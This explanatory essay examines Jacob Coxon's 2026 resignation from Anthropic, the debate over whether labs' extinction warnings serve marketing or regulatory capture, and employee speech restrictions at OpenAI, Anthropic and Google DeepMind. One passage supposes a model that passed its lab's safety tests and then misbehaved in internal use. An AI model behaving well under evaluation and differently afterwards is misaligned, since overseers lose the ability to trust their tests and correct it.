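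On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

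Coxon anticipated the marketing charge in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also backed the warning. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Anthropic's official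 statement said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. A similar resignation message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had reached 6 million. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) attributed the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. That is plausible, since Anthropic had largely escaped such rebukes before (Fortune, 2026), but views don't measure how many people were persuaded.

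Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, referring to Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In paddo's reading, Amodei's essay left Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

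According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous blunder or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The company first issued a reassuring statement, and then its chief executive agreed with much of the warning. If the post had been part of a campaign, the official statement should have sounded the same alarm, though Anthropic also didn't disown the post, as it might have done with a blunder. Its response looks more like improvisation than a campaign, although a company can also take advantage of a remark it did not plan.

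### The dispute over Coxon's motives

Coxon's finances don't fit the marketing theory well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity. But if he had wanted to profit from frightening people about AI, he could have waited two months and held shares in both companies.

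Critics also disputed how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, cited a report that he had been there about six weeks, but allowed that it might have been a few months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the labs, blamed an inaccurate AI-generated profile for some of the false claims about Coxon's tenure. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 but defended Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies were thinking. Coxon's three years inside labs qualify him to report what his colleagues say, regardless of how well he forecasts.

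A more serious challenge came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI before he worked on it at a lab. According to Goertzel, Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. In 2022 he allegedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Goertzel took the scholarship claim from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and conceded that the exact figure was "online gossip at this point".

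Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a committed believer who had entered the industry to change it and then timed his exit for maximum effect, though he granted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If this history is right, it weakens the story that Coxon's work as a programmer opened his eyes, because he may have interpreted what he saw in light of what he already believed. But it also makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote Anthropic.

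The timing of the announcement raised suspicions too. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him. As paddo points out, this implies a press embargo, which many people making an announcement would arrange. On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety advocates as clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews. One of the publication's anonymous sources said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, a prominent advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

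Coxon had denied working with outside organisations. Smith (2026) used the report to challenge that denial in an article for the conservative site RedState, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. Pirate Wires repeated the denial in its announcement but included no new reply from Coxon. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the announcement as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

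If the report is accurate, claims that rest on Coxon's word alone deserve more caution, but Hubinger's and Marks's statements do not depend on his honesty. The alleged campaign would also be the work of safety advocates, not Anthropic. The one connection Goertzel draws between the two is that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic. That is a reason to look for a shared interest, but not evidence that anyone coordinated the resignation with the company.

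### Whether danger sells AI

Tenbarge called the warnings a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". A company could profit from panic in at least three ways, and each would lead it to behave differently.

| The charge | What a company should do if it is true | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Exaggerate what its models can do, especially to buyers and investors | Staff are more frightened in private than in public |
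| Distant danger distracts from present harm | Talk about extinction and avoid talking about jobs, privacy or misuse | Concern about present harm holds up when people hear about extinction |
| Danger justifies rules that shut out rivals | Support rules that cost smaller competitors more than itself | The company supports rules that fall mainly on itself and other large labs |

Richard Seymour made this charge in the title of his September 2026 Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. The basic argument is that software powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough to do office work. Investors are buying a share of future profits, so a frightening account of what AI will become may impress them more than a modest account of what it does now. The company benefits from the warning immediately, even if the disaster never comes. Quartz read a January 2026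 essay by Amodei partly as a "positioning statement". The essay warned of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that could also be used to advertise the technology.

The marketing theory explains claims about power better than claims about control. Saying that a model can find weaknesses in almost any software might attract a customer, but saying that the company does not know how to control the model's successors is a much worse advertisement. Hubinger said something close to the latter, and Axios compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

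If the warnings were marketing, employees should also sound calmer among themselves than in public. Coxon reported that they sound more worried in private, and none of the senior colleagues who replied contradicted him. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more is harder to interpret, because senior staff know more about the models but also tend to own more shares.

Anthropic's customers seem to have been uneasy about its models but still interested in them. In *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, published in May 2026, Olson described a gathering in an English mansion where Amodei was due to meet the heads of 50 large European companies. Everyone there was thinking about Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and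 found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. So the warning about Mythos had substance, even if it also made the model more famous.

Anthropic's share offering doesn't settle whether its warnings are marketing, because nobody knows what investors would have paid if the company had never mentioned extinction. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that the company would have to describe the danger to the US securities regulator, and Anthropic did so in October. The shares still rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

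### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction charge is that talking about extinction takes time away from dealing with what AI is already doing. Companies might welcome the distraction even if they never planned it, because laws about copyright, privacy or layoffs would cost them money now. Marcus, who has no lab to promote, argued that a constant focus on end-of-the-world "fantasies" had made AI's existing harms worse.

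Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the psychological part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic AI risks. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured individuals' worries, but not the use of newspaper space or legislators' time, which are more limited.

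Labs have also publicised some of the harms they supposedly want people to forget. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A critic could answer that this warning also advertises how capable AI is, and that may be true, but the critic would then be replacing the distraction charge with the advertising one. If warnings about jobs count as advertising and silence about jobs counts as distraction, the theory can explain anything a company does.

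Strauss and colleagues found that universities neglected the risks of everyday use almost as much as companies did, so companies' research priorities offer little support for the charge. In messaging experiments by Trippenbach and colleagues, talk of extinction mobilised people less than talk of jobs or children did, which gives companies a possible reason to prefer it. If any company was trying this in September, it went badly, because Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres and now had another reason to do so.

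### Whether fear serves regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

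The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If a law required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend 50%. The large company might gain more from having fewer competitors than it spent on compliance. It would also have the lawyers and contacts to influence how officials applied the law.

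An AI company's warnings can serve its commercial interests even when they are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. An AI executive can be in both positions, sincerely afraid of the technology and well placed to profit from restricting it. Evidence that the executive is sincere therefore doesn't answer the charge, and the terms of the rules matter more.

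Amodei replied to Sacks by pointing to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI transparency law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. This is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic was using that law to crush startups, because the burden fell on Anthropic and a few other large companies. But one law doesn't disprove the broader charge. A mid-sized rival approaching the threshold might find the costs harder to bear than Anthropic would, and a company can support a mild law to try to avoid a stricter one.

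Amodei has continued to press governments to act faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His September essay on pacing invites more suspicion than a call for Coxon's temporary ban would, because pacing would let Anthropic keep improving its own models and a ban would not. If the leading labs agreed to slow down together, they could also compete less fiercely. Safety might require that, but competition authorities worry about such agreements for good reason.

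Anthropic's dealings with official testers were awkward for both sides of this dispute. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A lab would have reason to take part in official reviews and encourage others to follow whether it wanted the reviews as a barrier to competitors or feared its own models. The decision makes Anthropic look selective about who examines its work, and that criticism is fair whatever the company's motive.

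### Alexander's reply

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander argued against all three charges. He said that AI experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them, that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". If the first two claims are true, the fear can't have originated from corporate motives.

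For the first claim, he cited a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

A larger survey gives a different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Asked what one thing about AI most worried them, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

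O'Donovan and colleagues also criticised an earlier survey in the series that Alexander cited. The organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and they objected that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. A researcher who has never considered the matter may write down 10% because the form requires a number. The question O'Donovan and colleagues asked records only one worry per person, so it can miss concern about extinction. Someone could think extinction 10% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys can both be right, and together they suggest that many academics take extinction seriously but few are preoccupied with it.

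Neither result shows that outsiders are as worried as lab employees, which would require asking both groups the same question. Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% within ten years, but the survey question, as Alexander quotes it, sets no deadline, so a researcher who answered 10% might have been thinking of the next century. It is quite possible that outsiders worry enough to show that companies did not invent the fear, but less than lab employees do. Lab employees might worry more because they know more, because anxious people join labs, or because colleagues reinforce each other's fears.

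Some of Alexander's examples are less independent than they look. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton left Google in 2023 to campaign. Hinton now gives his warnings without that tie, but his views developed while he worked there. Alexander also lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit. According to Axios, Christiano had joined OpenAI's board a month before the essay appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, but he later wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with several co-authors, including Alexander.

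These people move in overlapping circles, and some of their organisations rely on the same donors, so their agreement counts for less than the same number of independent opinions would. When Akash shared an earlier Alexander essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter urged the movement to "set aside our all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Shared circles and donors are a good reason to discount a list of well-known campaigners, but a much weaker reason to discount a survey of 1,580 conference authors, most of whom have probably never met the campaigners.

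Alexander's second claim is better supported. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

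The 2013 discussion is very hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic, which was founded eight years later. Even the idea of coordinating to slow down predates the company. But someone who was sincere in 2013 could still be biased in 2026. They could have the same fear and, after founding a company, become too ready to believe that the company is the answer to it. The conclusions to check for bias are that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, that it can be trusted to set its own pace, and that slowing down doesn't require stopping. The 2013 discussion isn't evidence for any of them.

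Alexander counts it in Amodei's favour that he feared AI before he took the job, while Goertzel counts the same kind of history against Coxon. Both have a case, because a fear that predates the job is probably sincere but can't have come from anything the person saw there. A reader who wants to know what people have learned from the newest models could ask what changed the speaker's mind.

The argument that the plots would be foolish is the weakest of the three, because executives sometimes do foolish things and may expect to raise money long before any restrictions on their business arrive. Still, a company that tells the public it might kill everyone does invite such restrictions, and an executive who only wanted a higher share price could find safer ways to get it. Coxon's warning attracted politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called it "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders,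 who wanted to ban superintelligence and arranged a briefing for colleagues.

The charge could be true even if nobody planned to use the warnings as marketing. At a given lab, half the safety staff might sincerely want to warn the public about powerful future models, and the other half might just as sincerely want to publicise the faults of the current product. If managers promote the first group's work and keep sending the second group's back for revision, the public will mostly hear the warnings that suit the company. Holman and Bruner described the same process in medicine, where drug companies funded researchers who already agreed with them. Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere doesn't rule this out. Testing it would require records of which warnings managers encouraged and which they delayed.

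### Reassurance from people with a stake

People who say that AI is safe often also have something to gain. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction and, as Alexander notes, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from the startups he was defending. Goertzel leads artificial general intelligence projects that a ban would end. A Pentagon official who, according to Constantin, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" worked for a department that wants to use AI.

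Alexander's tests should apply to the optimists too. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction for years before he founded his company, though he worked for Meta during that time. Many researchers without company ties share his optimism. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A long record and independent support therefore suggest that the optimists are sincere, just as they do for the people giving warnings. The tests can help identify insincere claims, but they can't determine which of two sincere groups is right.

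A company's assurance that its product is safe is usually weak evidence, because the company has reason to give it whether or not it is true. Suppose an executive would call a new system safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the system was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 27% after hearing the executive call it safe. The same assurance from the independent expert in the earlier example would lower it to about 10%. Anthropic's statement about its strong safeguards is weak evidence for the same reason as the executive's.

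Coxon's testimony in Anthropic's favor is more convincing. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He said this the day after he resigned in protest, and it weakened his own case, so he had little reason to say it unless he believed it. However, he had worked there for only four months, training models rather than checking whether they were safe.

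## Contracts and company rules on what employees may say

In the posts announcing his resignation, Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Some lab employees could not have written those posts without breaking a contract, and others would have needed approval first. The restraints on what employees say range from clauses that a company can enforce in court to the discomfort of annoying a colleague. Readers who don't know which restraints apply to an employee can't tell what that employee's silence means.

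### What a non-disparagement clause forbids

A non-disparagement clause is the strictest restraint because it can forbid even true criticism, whereas defamation law penalises false statements. If someone breaches the clause, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. Some agreements also let the company withhold money.

In principle, the non-disparagement clause leaves people free to criticise the technology. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that a former DeepMind employee warned in September that time could be running out to prevent AI from killing all humans. Such a warning need not blame any company, but explaining it will often require describing what a particular company did, and that may count as disparagement.

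### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested, which often made up most of their wealth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, putting at risk equity that he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

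OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

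Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies.

The secrecy did separate harm by misleading people about what former employees' silence meant. In the earlier example, a reader lowered their estimate of danger from 30% to 10% because an independent expert stayed silent. But a former employee who keeps a promise not to criticise the company will stay silent whether or not the system is dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A reader who doesn't know about the promise will wrongly lower the estimate.

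In July 2024 The Washington Post reported a further complaint, in which whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the regulator. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

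### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident the company had asked at least some employees to sign them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had put them in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had started removing them on 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's retreat.

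McCandlish added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who had moved to DeepMind, replied that his agreement had been perfectly clear and had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

McCandlish's general promise was narrower than that release. He said Anthropic would not enforce old clauses against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety. A former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff could not be sure the promise covered them. In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of its models. That version required any future non-disparagement clause to leave people free to raise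 safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

Coxon's resignation two years later suggests that the commitment had some practical effect. He attacked Anthropic by name, and in its public reply the company defended its safeguards without invoking any contract.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

Google DeepMind's clauses attracted little attention until October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, ignored hers. She had joined the lab in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, and to a classified agreement that Google made with the Pentagon in April 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick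 leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October and began giving interviews.

Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she said that being sued by a company worth about $3.5 trillion was "different". Liguori told the BBC that her contract, in principle, banned her from criticising Google for the rest of her life.

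Her colleagues in Britain then looked at their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after seeing one of the contracts and interviewing two employees.

The employees had two main objections. One was that the public has a right to know about a technology that is so consequential and changes so fast. An employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said that criticism from insiders is "often" the only way people find out about harms. The other objection was that the clause could frighten people even if no court would uphold it. An employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

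Google replied that it did not enforce the ban against people who had left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, a spokesperson also confirmed that the company had recently removed the section extending the ban beyond employment from its contracts for new hires. Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

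The new contracts don't cover people who signed the old ones, and these employees want Google to amend theirs too. The executive's assurance gives them some protection, because if Google sued a former employee who had relied on it, the employee could cite it in court, and English judges sometimes hold companies to such promises. But a later executive could withdraw the assurance, and few people want to be the first to test it in court. An amended contract would spare them that risk.

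Both the assurance and the new contracts also apply only to former employees. According to Radar Digital, the change shortens the ban but does not lift it for current staff. An engineer who wants to criticise Google publicly may therefore have to resign first, and would then lose the access that made the criticism valuable.

It is hard to judge how much the clause silenced people. On 21 October the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch posted that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts (reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026). The Post's sources would talk only anonymously. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal and that several had criticised the deal in the press and on social media. Some of these employees may have had no such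 clause, since the contracts in dispute were British, and those who did were safer signing with hundreds of others than speaking alone.

Former employees have been blunter. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes campaigning unsuccessfully against the deal. As part of the campaign, he had lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and sent the chief executive a direct message. He writes that senior managers had insisted the company would not give in.

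The three companies' clauses differed mainly in what they threatened and how fully the company has withdrawn them.

| Company | Who signed | What they risked by criticising | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Departing employees | A lawsuit, with loss of vested equity for refusing to sign | Dropped the clause and released most former employees in May 2024 |
| Anthropic | People with severance agreements and some staff outside the US | A lawsuit | Began removing the clauses in June 2024 and promised not to enforce old ones against safety concerns |
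| Google DeepMind | An unknown number of UK staff | A lawsuit, or discipline while employed | Ended the lifetime ban for new hires and said it does not enforce the old one against leavers |

### Confidentiality clauses

A confidentiality clause covers only non-public information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test, and usually still applies after the employee leaves. Under a confidentiality clause alone, Liguori could say publicly that Google disgusts her, but she could not publish its internal documents. News reports often use the term non-disclosure agreement (NDA) more broadly, for any restrictive contract.

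Labs have good reasons for confidentiality clauses. A rival could copy an unreleased training method, and a criminal could exploit an unfixed weakness in a model's safeguards. Nearly everyone who wants employees to speak more freely accepts that labs should keep some secrets, so they mostly argue about how much the clauses should cover and who should decide.

Companies usually enforce confidentiality by firing people, and they have wide discretion over what counts as confidential. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company cited a line about planning for human-level AI by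 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. If his account is right, the company treated a forecast as secret even though its leaders were making similar ones in public.

An earlier case at Google shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell enforcement from retaliation. In January 2021 the company locked Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, out of its network. Fortune (2021) quoted Google's explanation that her account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with outside accounts. Mitchell had been publicly criticising Google's treatment of her former colleague Timnit Gebru. Google fired her the next month. A company might dismiss any employee who copied that many files, but it might also check a critic's files more closely.

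Confidentiality clauses also weaken the arguments that employees remain free to make. Suppose a researcher believes her lab's safety tests are inadequate because a model passed them and then misbehaved in internal use. She may write that she thinks the tests are inadequate, but she can't describe the incident. Even if the clause lets her state any opinion, readers may have to take her word for it, and where she works then has more influence on whether they believe her.

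### Review of publications

Most companies review their researchers' papers before publication. Reviewers look for trade secrets, security risks and mistakes, and they can delay a paper, ask for changes or refuse permission. An employee who publishes without permission risks dismissal. Employees can usually still discuss the same subject in a personal post if they leave out unpublished results. Outside evaluators, who test models under agreements with the labs, negotiate their own rights to publish.

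The best-known dispute began in late 2020, when Google told Gebru, who led the ethics team with Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant research and had been submitted for review only a day before its deadline. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Even if Dean was right, reviewers at a journal or conference could have made the same criticisms, and they would not have worked for a company that sells language models.

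Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for advanced AI, left in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. In an essay explaining his decision, he wrote that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He accepted that companies need some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's, but he found they had become too strict.

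Brundage also wanted to be less biased, and to seem so. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. His essay is a rare first-hand account of how a job affected what one person believed, what he said and how others received it. It gives some support to the idea that researchers act differently when people discount their views because of their employer, though in his case this led him to leave the company and argue more in public. OpenAI said that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, and offered to help with funding and early access to models.

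At DeepMind, concern about competitors led to tighter review of research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. According to the Financial Times, the lab could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

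Some of these scientists also said the lab had blocked papers for other reasons. One paper would have shown that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than a rival. Another exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the lab reportedly worried that publishing it would look like an attack on a competitor. DeepMind denied blocking papers about security weaknesses and said it regularly published such work. It said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

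Blocking an unfavourable safety comparison harms public argument more than delaying a paper on training methods, which mainly slows other engineers down, because it withholds the kind of result readers most need from insiders. The Financial Times report does not show how often such comparisons were blocked.

In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible economic harms. At least two members of the team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

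After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said it should build solutions to problems and not only publish research on them, because it was an actor in the world as well as a research institution. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work and the company had broadened its scope since hiring its first chief economist.

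Kwon's principle could bias what the public sees, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a team writes ten sound papers, five on jobs that AI might eliminate and five on work that it speeds up. If managers hold back four of the first five until the company has a solution to offer, and publish the other six, readers will see one worrying paper and five encouraging ones, even though every published paper is correct and nobody has suppressed a subject outright. This is the selective sharing that Weatherall and her colleagues modelled, except that the company is choosing among its own results.

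### Permission to speak to the press

Rules about talking to the media are usually less strict than rules about publishing papers. Companies generally want journalists' questions to go through communications staff, and employees who bypass those staff risk discipline. A DeepMind researcher has described needing permission for media work. The rules often don't cover personal posts, so a researcher may be able to post an opinion to thousands of followers on X but need permission to repeat it to a reporter.

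A company that requires employees to get permission before speaking publicly can control which subjects they discuss as well as who speaks. According to The Decoder, a former DeepMind press officer said the lab once banned discussion of the risk of human extinction. In May 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so any such ban had evidently lapsed by then or never applied to the lab's leaders. A ban of this kind would count against the theory that labs talk about extinction as marketing, since a company is unlikely to forbid talk that it thinks promotes its products.

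Another former DeepMind communications executive, Dex Hunter-Torricke, has nearly the opposite complaint. In a TIME profile republished by Inbox.lv, he recalls spending months on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. He felt that technology companies had pushed its focus towards speculative and technical risks and away from AI's effects on societies. The two accounts may differ because companies wanted different subjects discussed at different times. Each is one person's memory, but both suggest that someone other than the researchers was deciding which dangers to discuss.

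### Pressure without a rule

Employees can face pressure that doesn't come from a contract or policy. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, Liguori asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". A rule about tone can be fair, but this one made it difficult to share some news reports about the contract.

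Employees may also censor themselves because they fear for their careers. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's legal demands for documents from nonprofit groups that had opposed it. He began by saying that he was possibly risking his whole career. He kept his job, so he may have overestimated the danger, but his seniority may have protected him. A junior colleague who agreed with him had less to gain from finding out whether the company would tolerate such criticism.

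### The terms Carlsmith agreed

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms that left most of his writing unrestricted. He has since used that freedom to call for laws that would restrain the company. Liguori thought she had to risk a lawsuit to criticise her former employer. Brundage left his job partly to publish more.

Even so, the terms have limits. No agreement about opinions could free him to publish confidential information or protect him from social pressure.

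He also negotiated his terms individually. Anthropic knew that it was hiring a writer who had an audience and could have stayed in his old job. Most recruits have less leverage, and an engineer just out of university may not think to ask for such terms. A lab that wanted readers to trust its employees' independence could offer everyone the same terms and publish them. Readers could then interpret an employee's silence without knowing what that person had negotiated.

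### The Right to Warn letter

Employees have also tried to change the rules collectively. In June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements, current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Tech Newsday's *Employees say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are hiding dangers from the public* (2024) reports thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six remained anonymous, while Kokotajlo and Nanda were among those who gave their names.

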